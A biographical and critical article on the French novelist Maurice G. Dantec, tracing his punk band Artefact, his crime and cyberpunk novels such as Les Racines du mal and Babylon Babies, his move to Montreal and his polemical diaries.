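# Maurice G. Dantec: from Grenoble and Paris punk rock to novelist in Montreal

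## Childhood, punk bands and advertising work, 1959 to 1991

Maurice G. Dantec (1959–2016) was a French-born novelist, diarist and musician who combined crime fiction with science fiction and later brought Catholic ideas into both. He grew up mostly in the suburbs of Paris, played until about 1981 in a band that moved from punk to electronic music, and worked for a time in advertising. The Paris publisher Gallimard published his first novel, *La Sirène rouge* ("The Red Siren"), in 1993 and his second, *Les Racines du mal* ("The Roots of Evil"), in 1995. He moved to Montreal in 1998 and published *Babylon Babies* the next year. His polemical diary, *The Theatre of Operations*, came out in three volumes, in 2000, 2001 and 2007. According to Caroline De Mulder's *"Villa Vortex" de Maurice G. Dantec* (2017), *Villa Vortex* (2003) pleased neither the public nor Gallimard. A different publisher,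 Albin Michel, released *Cosmos Incorporated* in 2005. Dantec died in Montreal on 25 June 2016.

His first two novels appeared in the Série noire, Gallimard's crime fiction imprint. It began in 1945, largely with translations of British and American thrillers, and later published French crime writers too. Spurgeon (2013), a journalist who interviewed its editor Patrick Raynal in the 1990s, calls the series famous, and hardly any imprint was better known among those open to French crime writers. Critics also label Dantec a cyberpunk writer. Cyberpunk is science fiction, mostly from the 1980s on, about computer networks, altered bodies and failing states, and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is the usual example. *Postmodernisme et hybridation chez Maurice G. Dantec* (2019) places him among the heirs of the first cyberpunk writers but describes him as breaking with them in many ways, partly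 by claiming literature as a whole as his ancestry.

### Family and school

Dantec was born in Grenoble, at the foot of the French Alps, in June 1959. The French national library (BnF) record, *Maurice G. Dantec (1959-2016)*, gives the date as 13 June, but other biographies say 14 June.

The fullest account of his childhood, a short biographical note titled *Maurice G. Dantec* from the Dublin Literary Award, describes his family as communist. His father, a science journalist, and his mother, a dressmaker, both worked for the town of Ivry-sur-Seine, on the south-eastern edge of Paris. Communists had run Ivry for decades, and Dantec spent most of his childhood in these "red" suburbs. At five he had a series of violent asthma attacks, which left him with a fear of imminent death that lasted into adolescence. His parents separated, and he lived near Grenoble with his mother and sister for more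 than five years. The note doesn't date this period, but it probably fell between the first asthma attacks and the age of twelve, when by his own account he was at school in Ivry.

It is hard to judge how far to trust these details. The journalist father, the seamstress mother and the childhood in Ivry appear in nearly the same words on many websites, including PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site. These accounts seem to derive from a single note, so their agreement confirms very little. The story of the asthma and the fear of death presumably came from Dantec himself, since few other people could have supplied it.

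In a diary entry of 27 July 2000, published in English by The Brooklyn Rail as *The Theatre of Operations*, Dantec disputed press accounts of his youth. He wrote that he was twelve when he met Jean-Bernard Pouy at the lycée Romain-Rolland in Ivry. Pouy, later a well-known crime novelist, was in charge of the school's cultural activities and ran its film club. The pupils saw French and American classics, the Marx Brothers, Tarkovsky's *Andrei Rublev*, Peter Watkins's *Punishment Park*, and Chris Marker's *La Jetée*, a short film about a time traveller after a nuclear war.

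Pouy may have awakened the boy's interest in crime fiction, as the usual biography states, but Dantec himself recalled films, two of them set in bleak imagined futures or near-futures. He credited Nietzsche, Kafka, Dostoevsky, William Burroughs, the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick, and the Situationist International, the group of radical artists and theorists around Guy Debord, with forming him at this age. None of them were crime writers in the Série noire mould. Pouy's practical importance came much later, when he pointed Dantec towards a publisher.

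The diary entry had a political purpose. A reviewer in the Geneva newspaper *Le Temps* had called Dantec an émigré spewing "ex-leftist bile", and other journalists had drawn conclusions from his acquaintance with Pouy. Dantec replied that he had been a leftist for about one school term, around 1974, in a Trotskyist group called the Youth Alliance for Socialism, and had left it in the autumn after a row. He would have been fourteen or fifteen. He did not mention in that reply that his parents were communists. If the Dublin note is right about his parents, "ex-leftist" was an unfair description of his own commitments but a reasonable guess about his background.

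### What punk meant in France

Dantec claimed that his reading, and then punk, rescued him from left-wing politics. He saw punk as almost the opposite of the left-wing protest music that many people remember.

French punk around 1977 was small and unusually literary. David (2011), in *Une chic aventure électrique*, starts from the view, common among historians of the movement, that the important musicians were in London and New York while Paris had the writers. One historian David quotes describes French punk as the concern of a fairly small club of Parisian snobs. Gallix, in *The Young Parisians*, ranks Paris alongside London and New York as a centre of "pre-punk" activity. The two views are compatible, since Gallix is writing about the years leading up to punk, when French poets and theorists gave the English and Americans some of their ideas and looks.

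The most influential of the Paris writers was the rock critic Yves Adrien. In a January 1973 article, before the Sex Pistols existed, Adrien called for rock music that was violent, short-lived and adolescent, and he welcomed teenagers' preference for bubblegum over Marxism. Patrick Eudeline, a younger critic who also sang in the punk band Asphalt Jungle, likewise criticized political militants in a 1977 book. Penot-Lacassagne (2018), in *Novölittérature… à la brisure des années 1970*, reads Eudeline's book and three others of the period as the record of a break, in which the hopes of May 1968, the month of student revolt and general strike, had collapsed and this generation had no other future to replace them.

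Dantec's account, written more than twenty years later, recognisably follows Adrien's, and he names Adrien as one of the critics from whose articles the Sex Pistols' manager, Malcolm McLaren, took the word "punk". In The Brooklyn Rail extract he describes the movement of 1976–77 as the invention of a few dandies, writers and musicians, who drew on the Velvet Underground, David Bowie, the Stooges and Kraftwerk. He says it acted on him as an "antidote" to the Leninism of his surroundings. He counts the small size of the circle in its favour, whereas historians tend to treat it as a weakness.

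He also argues that an art of provocation dies once it can be sold, because buyers want the same gesture repeated. The only way to stay faithful to it is to abandon it early: "To be punk in 1976-1977 meant not being punk in 1978-1979". His model was John Lydon, who broke up the Sex Pistols in January 1978, when record companies were ready to market them worldwide. Lydon came back some months later with Public Image Ltd, a colder group built on mechanical bass rhythms and abrasive guitar. Dantec recalled that the Paris audience greeted the new group with spit and insults. He had only contempt for the French punk of the early 1980s, with its slogans and street theatre. He thought bands such as Bérurier Noir had handed the music back to the militants.

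Dantec's claim that punk was anti-leftist from the start is one-sided, and it suited him because he was answering people who called him a former leftist. The texts David discusses support him up to a point, since Adrien and Eudeline did despise militants. But Alain Pacadis, the third of David's writers, had belonged to a revolutionary student committee in 1968 and still proposed in 1977 to analyse punk with dialectical materialism. The Clash, whom Pacadis interviewed, called themselves the most political group on the English scene. Politics was in punk from early on, and Dantec's idea of a pure first wave depends to some extent on which early punks he chose to claim as predecessors.

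### État d'urgence and Artefact

Dantec's own band was first called État d'urgence ("State of Emergency") and then Artefact. *Artefact*, a brief band history by the record label Minimal Wave, names him as founder with Éric Vennettilli and Marc L'Azou; Jean-Paul Ruard replaced L'Azou, and Jean Ternisien joined later. Dantec played keyboards. The copied biography calls État d'urgence one of the first French punk acts, but there is little evidence for this. David quotes Eudeline as saying that the groups he saw at the first punk concerts in the rue Mouffetard were Man Ray, Contingent Anonyme, Métal Urbain and his own Asphalt Jungle. The abstract of *Au tout début du punk parisien* (Zénouda, 2016), a study of the years 1972 to 1977, names Strike Up, Loose Heart and Angel Face. État d'urgence is in neither list, though it may have existed without anyone outside its circle noticing, as many school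 bands do.

The dates in the copied biography do not fit together well either. PaperBackSwap's version says that Dantec formed the band "after graduating from college" in the late 1970s and that it changed its name in 1977. He turned eighteen, the usual age for finishing the French lycée, in June of that year, so he cannot have had a degree. Perhaps a translator mistook the French *collège*, a lower secondary school that pupils leave at about fifteen, for an American college. If so, a band of teenagers in 1976 or 1977 is quite possible.

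The earliest dated trace of the group's activity is *Crash*, an experimental Super 8 short shot in 1977 by "Riton V", whom the online radio station NTS identifies as Vennettilli. The film was loosely inspired by J. G. Ballard, an English novelist who wrote about car accidents and technological obsession. The group's first records came out in 1979. They were a single and a longer maxi-single called *M.A.E.*, for "massacre at the electrode". NTS dates the band to 1979–1980, which covers the records but not the film.

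Artefact released only one album, *Agit'Pop*. Minimal Wave and NTS date it to 1980, but the collectors' catalogue 45worlds dates it to 1981 and lists it on the Celluloid label next to another 1981 release. The difference would be explained if the record was finished in 1980 and went on sale in 1981. According to Minimal Wave, internal tensions split the group soon after the album, so it broke up in late 1980 or, more probably, in 1981, the year other biographies give. The 1977 renaming is much less certain because the copied note is the only source for it.

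The same note lists the band's supposed models as Suicide, a New York duo of voice and cheap electronics; Devo, an American group that played stiff, robotic rock in matching uniforms; Kraftwerk, the German pioneers of purely electronic pop; Talking Heads; and Public Image Ltd. Public Image Ltd did not exist before 1978, so the list can describe only the later Artefact, not the band that may have taken the name in 1977. Dantec likewise dated his turn from punk to "cold wave", the chilly synthesiser style that followed it, to the winter of 1978, and remembered the clothes as "gray Soviet costumes". According to Minimal Wave, the studio recordings show the same change, running from basic punk to more experimental pieces that mix funk, pop and new wave. Some listeners compared them to the Pop Group, a Bristol band.

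This music sounded very different from the guitar punk of the Clash or the Ramones, who played two or three fast chords over live drums. The French precedent was Métal Urbain. Punk77's *Metal Urbain* describes a band that used no bass or conventional drums, sang in French on principle, and sounded cold and mechanical, somewhere between the Sex Pistols and Suicide. British listeners took to them more readily than French ones did. Dantec admired them and called them "the French Suicide". Artefact also used electronic sounds and French words, but added dance rhythms. According to PaperBackSwap's note, Dantec called the result "Hard-Muzak", a mixture of industrial music and disco. Muzak is the background music played in shops and lifts to soothe customers, and the name jokes about making it harsh.

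The track list of *Agit'Pop* has the same humour. The title puns on "agitprop", the Soviet term for political propaganda, and "pop". The nine tracks include "Soviet Comet", "Sex Computer", "Consommateurs" ("Consumers") and "Internationale", presumably the socialist anthem, for which 45worlds lists no composer. The catalogue credits Dantec on the other eight, six with Ruard and two with Ternisien, but does not separate words from music. *Maurice G. Dantec*, from his American publisher Semiotext(e), describes him as a former songwriter for a rock group. Most likely he wrote the lyrics and his bandmates wrote most of the music. If so, he was writing about computers, sex and consumer society more than ten years before his first novel. NTS describes the early songs as "cyber-punk" in hindsight, since the word came into use only in the 1980s.

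The band had little impact at the time. Minimal Wave mentions only one piece of press, an issue of the magazine *Actuel* that included an interview with Ternisien and grouped Artefact with the "modern young people" of the new decade, alongside the singers of Taxi Girl and Marquis de Sade. Penot-Lacassagne recalls that *Actuel* was then predicting a vigorous, technological and cheerful 1980s.

### Advertising, and music after Artefact

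Almost nothing is recorded of Dantec's life between the end of Artefact and 1991. He worked in advertising, but the biographies disagree about when. In the most common version, he wrote copy while he was still in the band. The biographical note in The Brooklyn Rail places his copywriting in the early 1990s, just before he turned to fiction. Semiotext(e) calls him a former "advertising executive", which may refer to the same job. He could have done such work in both periods. None of these biographies names an agency or a campaign. According to the Dublin Literary Award, he decided to write seriously in 1991, the year he turned thirty-two.

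Dantec returned to music after he became a published novelist. From 1997 he worked with Richard Pinhas, one of the heroes of his youth, in a project called Schizotrope. Pinhas was the guitarist and electronic musician behind Heldon, a French group of the 1970s that Dantec counted among the true forerunners of punk. Schizotrope made three albums and toured North America in 1999, and the American science fiction writer Norman Spinrad was also involved. Dantec also wrote lyrics for the French rock band No One Is Innocent and sang on their album *Utopia*. He later collaborated with the punk group Dead Sexy Inc.

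## The first crime novels and their thinking machine, 1992 to 1997

### Raynal and the 500-page manuscript

In 1992, a year after he decided to write seriously, Dantec took Pouy's advice and sent a manuscript of about 500 pages to Patrick Raynal at the Série noire. The Dublin Literary Award describes it as huge, handwritten and unpublishable, but says Raynal saw in it "the signs of a literary phenomenon" and strongly encouraged him to write other works. "Handwritten" may be a mistranslation. The French word *manuscrit* covers any text an author submits, typed or not, and the same English note has "the collection Thriller" for the Série noire.

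Raynal was new to the job, having taken over the series from Robert Soulat in 1991, according to Gallimard. He was also a novelist. Spurgeon's *Patrick Raynal* (2021), an interview from 1996, introduces him as the author of more than ten crime novels. By then the imprint had brought in a generation of French writers, including Didier Daeninckx, Thierry Jonquet, Daniel Pennac and Pouy. Because Pouy was recommending Dantec to his own publisher, the 500-page manuscript probably got a more patient reading than an unknown writer's normally would.

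### *La Sirène rouge*

Gallimard published Dantec's first novel, *La sirène rouge*, on 15 September 1993. SF Encyclopedia's *Dantec, Maurice G* dates it to 1992, but a French library catalogue gives the copyright year as 1993. The novel also won the 1994 Trophée 813 for the best French-language crime novel of the year, which fits publication in autumn 1993. The 1992 date is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a confusion with the year of the first manuscript.

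The novel follows a chase across Europe. A young girl tells the police that her mother is a murderer, then runs away to look for her supposedly dead father. Hugo Cornelius Toorop, a former soldier, joins her and protects her from her mother. In the catalogue summary, he is a soldier of fortune in a mysterious organisation of international brigades that fights the Serbs, so the novel drew on the Yugoslav wars while they were still going on.

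Hippolyte, in *Paranoia and Christianity in Maurice Dantec's Crime Fiction* (2009), describes Toorop as a reclusive hit-man who redeems himself by sacrifice, a different moral figure from a volunteer in a foreign war. The essay is mainly about *Cosmos Incorporated*, whose hero is a hit-man, and that may have influenced the description. The sacrifice can't be Toorop's death, since he returns in *Babylon Babies*. Hippolyte also finds in this first book the themes of the later ones: a corrupt society, the need for salvation and the search for a father. The search for a father is the book's plot, but the need for salvation is easier to see for a critic who already knows the religious novels.

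Olivier Megaton's film of the book came out in August 2002, with Jean-Marc Barr as Toorop and Asia Argento as the detective who hears the girl's accusation. In the film, the mother runs a crime syndicate and the girl heads for Portugal. Norman Spinrad was one of the four screenwriters. The film cost about $6 million and grossed $1.4 million. Vin Diesel played Toorop in *Babylon A.D.*, the 2008 film of *Babylon Babies*, but Mittone (2023), in *Le radici del male*, mistakenly names him as the lead in Megaton's film.

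### *Les Racines du mal*

Gallimard published the second novel, which is 635 pages long, on 21 April 1995. It opens from the point of view of a delusional killer, Andreas Schaltzmann, who in the first sentence starts killing because his stomach is rotting. He believes that Nazis and aliens have secretly enslaved the earth, that the separate nations shown on television are a fiction to hide this, and that he alone is resisting. He feeds on his victims' blood, and the press calls him the vampire of Vitry-sur-Seine, a town next to Ivry, where Dantec lived as a child.

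In Mittone's summary, Schaltzmann's history partly explains him. He was born in Germany, his father's work kept the family moving, his parents quarrelled, and his mother insulted him continually. At twenty he entered a psychiatric hospital. He seemed to recover, then withdrew, believing that outside forces were hunting him. In December 1993 he shoots himself in the mouth at Utah Beach in Normandy, near the war memorial, but survives and is arrested.

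The narrator, Arthur Darquandier, enters at this point, when he joins a team studying the prisoner. He is a cognitive scientist who builds computer simulations of human behaviour. His colleagues include Svetlana Terekhovna, from a Russian school of psychologist-hypnotists, and Stefan Gombrowicz, a neuropsychiatrist who has worked with American institutions. They first have to establish whether Schaltzmann was sane, because a court must choose between prison, an asylum and treatment outside.

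Some of the murders do not look like Schaltzmann's, but the authorities are inclined to blame him for all of them anyway. He escapes and, some years later, sets fire to himself, but people keep disappearing and bodies turn up in various parts of Europe. Darquandier now has to find out how many killers there are, whether they know one another, and what plan might connect the deaths.

The novel won two French science fiction awards, the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire and the Prix Rosny-Aîné. It also sold well. Hippolyte calls it a hit, and D'Andrea, in *Il serial killer cyberpunk*, a 2023 review of the Italian reissue, calls it one of the unlikeliest bestsellers in publishing history and says that it instantly reached the top of the charts. But neither gives a sales figure, and D'Andrea was writing as an enthusiast almost thirty years later, so it is hard to say how well it sold. D'Andrea also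 says that Raynal wanted the book for the Série noire against all commercial logic, which is believable of a long novel that mixes serial murder with linguistics, neuroscience and Jewish mysticism. Mittone, however, says that for years people took Dantec for a marginal writer who imitated American cyberpunk. D'Andrea and Mittone were both introducing him to Italian readers, and his reputation in Italy may have lagged well behind his success in France.

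### What the neuromatrix does

Darquandier's main instrument is the neuromatrix, an artificial intelligence that he helped to develop. *Hanter la machine* (Bréan, 2017), a study of computers in French science fiction, quotes the novel's description of NeuroNext, the project behind it. Many processors work side by side in a network modelled on neurons, using chips that combine nanotechnology with optical circuits. The network "virtually" reproduces the architecture of the human brain. Darquandier compares the plan to the ideas of the wildest science fiction writers.

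The finished machine is a rounded black device with a screen on which organic shapes pulse. It can enter any computer system, so it can use data from other machines as well as the facts of each crime. Mittone describes the neuromatrix as working in two stages. It first gathers data and compiles them according to its programming. In the second stage, it works interactively, looking for new associations of ideas and asking new questions. It then builds models of how a person is likely to behave, which appear on the screen as blurred, ghostly faces.

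The program uses generative grammar, Noam Chomsky's approach to language, which looks for the rules that let speakers produce an unlimited number of sentences. Presumably the machine is meant to treat crimes similarly, as products of rules in the killer's mind. The characters also repeatedly call its reasoning "rhizomatic". The philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used the rhizome, an underground stem that spreads sideways, as an image for a network without a centre, in which any point can connect with any other.

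In the novel, the neuromatrix also holds conversations. It recognises the person in front of it and can take on that person's appearance and personality. It is aware of its own existence but remains bound to its programmer.

The hunt for the murderers brings these abilities together. Darquandier starts with killings that don't resemble Schaltzmann's, disappearances, bodies in different countries, and deaths that occur after the chief suspect has died. Compiling this evidence doesn't show whether it comes from one travelling murderer, several unconnected ones or an organised group. The decisive step depends on a component that Dantec calls the "schizo-processor", which simulates a psychotic mind. Bréan contrasts the computer, which processes data, with this simulated brain, which imposes meaning on them.

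The novel makes clever use of paranoia. Hippolyte defines the paranoiac as someone who tries to find order in chaos and sees a deliberate plan in a world that has none. Schaltzmann's paranoia led him to believe in aliens, but the murders Darquandier is studying really are connected. The killers form a group, exchange macabre rituals in virtual space and treat murder as a game. A mind that refuses to accept coincidence therefore has an advantage over an investigator who waits for proof of each link, and it helps Darquandier track the group down.

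Fieu (2018), in *Le post-humain comme monstre messianique dans Babylon Babies de Maurice. G. Dantec*, says that Schaltzmann helps Darquandier close the case at the end of the novel, but in Mittone's summary Schaltzmann has burned to death long before then. Both could be right if the help comes from a simulation of Schaltzmann's mind inside the machine.

Mittone stresses that the neuromatrix can be wrong, because its core is chaotic by design and it gives different results each time. A detective can use its answer as a lead, but a court could hardly accept it as evidence, since running the program again might not confirm it. The simulated psychotic also grows more independent as the story goes on, until it threatens to take control of the main program. Bréan sees the psychotic as a kind of unconscious for the machine, and argues that the novel's first true artificial intelligence comes out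 of its struggle with the main program.

An ordinary police database returns the records that match a query, so it would contain the clues without connecting them. Mittone compares the neuromatrix with later predictive policing software, which uses past offences, places, seasons and even the weather to estimate where crime will happen or who will reoffend. Both are meant for prediction, but those programs calculate risks from statistics, while Dantec's machine imitates an individual mind. The machine has a casing and a screen but no body that can move around, so it is not a robot either. A human profiler comes closest, because profilers also infer a personality from scattered traces. However, they rely on training and earlier cases, and cannot run a working copy of the murderer and question it.

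In *Babylon Babies* (1999), Dantec made the psychotic mind the natural model for the whole machine. According to a passage that Fieu quotes, nature made "the human mutant", the schizophrenic, five centuries before its technical mirror image, the neuromatrix, appeared. Fieu takes this to mean that the machine is a scientific copy of something nature had already produced. In the 1995 novel, engineers set out to reproduce the human brain in general, and the psychotic mind was a simulation running in one processor.

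The idea is weak as an account of schizophrenia because it rests on the picture of a "multiple" brain, which reflects the popular confusion of schizophrenia with multiple personality. Fieu, who is sympathetic to Dantec, concedes that psychiatrists regard such views as romantic and that the illness tends to impair memory, learning and judgement. Dantec did build on the finding that the brain forms abnormal connections during hallucinations. He also knew the work of R. D. Laing, the Scottish psychiatrist who thought that madness could be a breakthrough as well as a breakdown.

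### Crime fiction or cyberpunk

Critics in 1995 had trouble classifying *Les Racines du mal*. D'Andrea reports that they settled on "Cyber Polar", *polar* being French slang for a crime novel. A crime imprint published the book, and science fiction juries awarded it prizes.

The book can be classed as crime fiction because of its plot, which has murders, a suspect who did not commit all of them, and an investigator who finds the other culprits. Its epigraph comes from Robin Cook, the English crime novelist better known as Derek Raymond. Bréan calls the book a "conjectural" crime novel, meaning a police story that speculates about technology. He also notes that France never had a cyberpunk movement in the strict sense, only writers who borrowed the images and ideas of the American one. William Gibson's characters live in a world that computer networks have already transformed, while Dantec's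 are still building the first machines of that kind.

Bréan also contrasts Gibson's artificial minds, which arise from computation alone and remain strange to the people around them, with the thinking machines in French novels of the 1980s and 1990s. French novelists tended to give the machine something human to start from, such as a dead man's memories, a lover's feelings or, in the case of Dantec's schizo-processor, a madman's delusions.

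The article *Postmodernisme et hybridation chez Maurice G. Dantec* attributes his break with cyberpunk instead to his ambitions as a stylist and his celebration of the powers of language. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns what the machine is made of and the other how Dantec writes. "Crime novel" is still the better description of the book as a whole, because the murder investigation would remain without the neuromatrix, though it would be much less interesting, and the machine does little in the story except investigate.

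Dantec had little patience with the boundary between genres. He told Spurgeon in the mid-1990s that his generation had grown up reading science fiction, noir and literary novels together, without preconceptions. He said science fiction was becoming "the literature of the present", because what had been fantasy in 1970 was now everyday life. He cited Spinrad, who recalled that people had laughed at his prediction of a president elected by television, twelve years before Reagan. This is a fair defence of the killers' online game, which readers would soon find easy to imagine, but it works less well for a conscious computer with a psychotic inside it, which was still plainly science fiction in 1995.

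His next piece of fiction, the novella *Là où tombent les anges* ("Where the Angels Fall"), leaned further that way and is usually classed as cyberpunk. It appeared in a supplement to the newspaper *Le Monde* on 21 September 1995, for the fiftieth anniversary of the Série noire. D'Andrea treats the commission as proof of Dantec's sudden fame and says that *Le Monde* had never before asked a writer for an unpublished story, but the anniversary, over which Raynal presided, is at least as likely a reason. D'Andrea also gives the story's title as *Dieu porte-t-il des lunettes noires ?* ("Does God Wear Dark Glasses?"), which is the title of a short book published in 2003. Dantec took the novella's themes of decadence and apocalypse further in *Babylon Babies*.

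## The move to Montreal and the idea of a successor to humanity, 1998 to 2003

### Leaving France

Most biographies say Dantec moved to Montreal in 1998. SF Encyclopedia dates his time in Canada from 1999, but the same entry misdates his first novel by a year, so 1998 is the safer date. He later took Canadian citizenship. The BnF lists him as a participant in a National Film Board of Canada production, apparently the documentary *Opération Dantec* (2000), so Canadian film-makers took an interest in him fairly quickly.

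Dantec's reasons for leaving are harder to establish. Fieu writes that he fled Europe after being on the ground in the Bosnian war, and that he had come to see Europe as a failed continent, incapable of uniting. Fieu gives no source for the first claim. Lambert (2009), in *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, partly supports it. He writes that Dantec stayed several times in Sarajevo, where he was for a time attached to Sufism, the mystical tradition in Islam. Dantec defended a multicultural Bosnia and often attacked Western governments for their hesitation during the Yugoslav wars. But Lambert does not date the stays or say that Dantec fought or worked as a reporter. Dantec's fictional mercenary, Toorop, did fight in Bosnia, and people may have attributed some of the character's past to the author.

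The dates don't suggest a flight either. The war ended in late 1995, and Dantec moved more than two years later.

Dantec's explanations for the move vary. Lambert reports that he called it a voluntary exile, and *Wrestling with the Angel* (Boileau, 2020) uses the phrase "cultural refugee". In the third volume of his diary, written between 2002 and 2006, Dantec said he had not left "nascent Eurabia" to find a copy of it in North America. "Eurabia" comes from a conspiracy theory in which European leaders surrender the continent to Islam. The word became widely known only in the 2000s, and in the 1990s Dantec was defending Bosnia's Muslims, so he seems to have come up with this reason after the move. Anger at Europe's conduct in Bosnia is a more plausible motive for leaving in 1998, though probably not the only one.

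### *Babylon Babies*

Gallimard published *Babylon Babies* on 12 March 1999 in La Noire, a companion series to the Série noire. The story takes place in 2014, in a world of permanent war where Siberia is seceding and the countries on China's borders are fighting. Toorop, the hero of *La Sirène rouge*, has to escort a young woman, Marie Zorn, from Siberia to Quebec. His employers are obscure companies linked to a New Age sect. Marie is supposed to be smuggling a virus, but Toorop discovers that she is pregnant with genetically altered twin girls.

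Lambert explains that the sect wants human cloning as a route to a kind of immortality. A scientist shunned by his colleagues for creating mutant animals does the cloning for a Russian criminal organisation. Marie, the twins' surrogate mother, has severe schizophrenia, which affects the pregnancy in a way the cloners did not foresee. Darquandier, who built the neuromatrix in *Les Racines du mal*, tells Toorop that Marie herself is "the next stage", the one that comes just after man. In a later conversation, the characters speak of a "post-human mutation" produced jointly by natural evolution and artificial techniques.

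Dantec also put a version of himself into the book as Dantzik, a science fiction writer with a similar life story. Dantzik predicted such events in a long novel fifteen years earlier and now finds himself taking part in them.

Before the birth, scans show that the twins' cells give off about a hundred times the normal amount of light. Toorop then sees two apparently ordinary babies, blonde and very pale, and reflects sourly that they would delight a crank who believed in an Aryan race. Their violet eyes have an electric glow. Fieu says they can connect themselves to anything living or technical, perceive the DNA of other creatures and know the whole history of the world. Marie, who has a lesser form of the same ability, links her mind to a military satellite and destroys the sect before she dies. A party of hackers, scientists and shamans takes the girls to a Pacific island, which Darquandier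 calls "our Island of Doctor Moreau", after H. G. Wells's novel about a surgeon who turns animals into half-humans.

Fieu calls Dantec a convinced Darwinian, while Boileau says Dantec's taste for unorthodox science led him to reject Darwinism. The plot supports Boileau's view, because Darwin's theory requires selection to sort many small inherited differences over many generations, and the twins appear in a single birth. Fieu compares them to the "hopeful monster" of the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt, a drastic inherited abnormality that happens to suit its surroundings, and concedes that the idea is non-Darwinian.

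The American press Semiotext(e) published Noura Wedell's English translation in 2005. Mathieu Kassovitz's film, *Babylon A.D.*, came out in 2008, starring Vin Diesel, Michelle Yeoh and Charlotte Rampling. StudioCanal and Twentieth Century Fox financed it, and Kassovitz quarrelled publicly with Fox around the time of its release.

### Deleuze, Laing and Narby

Marie's illness is the link between present-day people and the twins, and Dantec assembled it from three main sources.

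Dantec took from Deleuze the idea of the schizophrenic as someone who reaches other realities and breaks society's rules. In their joint work, Deleuze and Guattari distinguished the free, unstructured thinking they admired from the condition of a hospital patient, but Dantec largely dropped the distinction. Boileau points out that he habitually took Deleuze's images literally. Marie, for example, experiences herself as a "network-flower" open to every passing form of life, as if the rhizome had become her nervous system. In the first volume of his diary, Dantec presented the schizophrenic as the true man of knowledge because he is multiple, like a mass of cells.

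Dantec took his historical story from R. D. Laing, who imagines, in a passage that Fieu quotes, that people of the future will look back on our enlightened age as a dark one. They will see that what we called schizophrenia was one of the ways in which light began to enter closed minds, often through quite ordinary people. Laing was writing in the 1960s, when critics of psychiatry regarded asylums as prisons, and he meant to change how doctors and families treated patients, whereas Dantec turned his hope into a stage of evolution.

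The third source, the anthropologist Jeremy Narby, gave him a biological mechanism. Narby lived among Amazonian people in Peru and wanted to know how they had identified so many useful plants. The shamans told him that the plants had taught them through visions brought on by ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink. Narby noticed that twin serpents recur in South American art and resemble the double helix of DNA. He concluded in *The Cosmic Serpent* that the drink lets shamans perceive life at the molecular level. Critics strongly attacked this claim, with good reason. Two coiled snakes are a simple shape that artists could arrive at without seeing a molecule, and the resemblance does not explain how a brain could read DNA. The idea is still useful in the novel, where a shaman needs a drug to make contact for a few hours but the twins are born with a permanent connection to the parts of DNA that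 biologists do not yet understand.

The psychiatrists' objection to this romantic view of schizophrenia also applies to Marie. The diagnostic manual that Fieu cites, the DSM-5, lists five kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech, severely disorganised or catatonic behaviour, and reduced emotional expression or similar losses. A diagnosis requires at least two of them for a significant part of a month, including at least one of the first three. Marie hallucinates, but her most important trait, the "several contradictory identities" that she finds in layers like the strata of an open-cast mine, is not on the list. In the novel, she has to contain many people so that the twins can go on to connect with everyone.

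### The machine of the third species

In the same year as the novel, Dantec published an essay in *La Nouvelle Revue française* called "La Littérature comme machine de troisième espèce" ("Literature as a Machine of the Third Species"). De Mulder quotes its definition of literature as a cyborg machine connected to "the forces in man", or "a mental genetic code". A cyborg is a human with mechanical parts, but Dantec applies the term to a book.

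The essay sets out a programme for writers. Dantec wanted them to work like biochemists, decoding genes and assembling them into a last Frankenstein's monster. He also wanted them to put literature and the world into a particle accelerator and begin by studying the damage. In practice this meant crossing genres. Lambert quotes a passage in which the novel of the future starts from the margins (noir, science fiction and underground culture) and combines the thriller with war journalism, espionage and psychedelic experiment. Dantec also said that every book is a machine, "that is to say a living being".

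*Babylon Babies* was an early attempt at such a book, and critics complained that it went off in all directions. Dantec partly agreed, telling the interviewer Richard Comballot in 2001 that he had been trying to give a novel the same form as the scientific theories behind it, and that there were still many misfires. He thought a story told in a straight line could not show how its different levels acted on one another. That is a respectable aim, but a scientific theory does not determine the shape of a story, and a reader who finds the book chaotic can't tell whether the chaos comes from Dantec's use of thermodynamics or from poor construction.

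He returned to the phrase on 11 May 2007, in a lecture to a congress of the Association francophone pour le savoir, a Quebec learned society. The machine of the third species, previously a book, was now the "brain-machine", a machine that can think and is part human. He said that once it reaches that stage, it enters human beings at the level of their genes, and silicon and carbon, or proteins and bytes, become interchangeable. In his account, the machine defeats man when nobody can perceive any "ontological difference" between the two species, meaning a difference in the kind of being they are.

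This is an unusual idea of victory. Fieu mentions the more familiar one, the "Singularity", when artificial intelligence overtakes the human mind, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected around 2045. Dantec's machine could win without being cleverer than anyone, either because machines had become more like people or because people had become more like machines. The second possibility worried him more. His wording leaves open whether the difference between them has gone or may still exist but can no longer be perceived. It is not clear who has lost if the difference has gone, and if it still exists, the machine has won only in the sense that people have forgotten what they are.

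Dantec used the same phrase in 1999 for something that writers should build and in 2007 for something that would put an end to man. In both versions the machine works by joining itself to what is deepest in a person. The genetic code was a metaphor in 1999 for what a book might do to its reader, but by 2007 he meant actual genes.

### The first two volumes of *The Theatre of Operations*

Dantec started *The Theatre of Operations*, subtitled "metaphysical and polemical journal", in 1999. Gallimard published the first volume, *Manuel de survie en territoire zéro* ("Survival Manual for Territory Zero"), in 2000 and the second, *Laboratoire de catastrophe générale* ("Laboratory of General Catastrophe"), in 2001. The volumes mix insults, aphorisms and geopolitics with notes on his reading, much of it scientific. Dantec called them a "bazaar" of the twentieth century. Boileau treats the diaries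 as the place where Dantec worked out ideas for his novels, and thinks neither can be read properly without the other.

Dantec's model was Léon Bloy (1846–1917), a French Catholic novelist and pamphleteer who published his own furious diaries and regarded himself as a prophet. The BnF credits Dantec with a preface to Bloy's novel *Le Désespéré* (1887). Dantec took from Bloy the theme of decadence and the manner of the "imprecator", Lambert's word for a writer who curses his age. He declared his sympathy for "reactionary Catholicism" in the first volume, some years before his baptism. According to Lambert, Dantec entirely rejected the antisemitism of the nineteenth-century Catholic polemicists.

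One of his main targets was the belief in progress. He called the idea that technology alone could set people free one of the most grotesque masquerades of the twentieth century. He saw the millennium celebrations as a symptom of a worn-out civilisation, and he wrote of France as a country whose death had already been announced. French publishing also annoyed him. He saw it as split between "noble" literature, which kept to psychological realism, and genre fiction, where people accepted their low rank and often could not tell good books from bad. The space between the two was "territory zero", which gave the first volume its title. In English, Burroughs, Ballard and Philip K. Dick filled that space.

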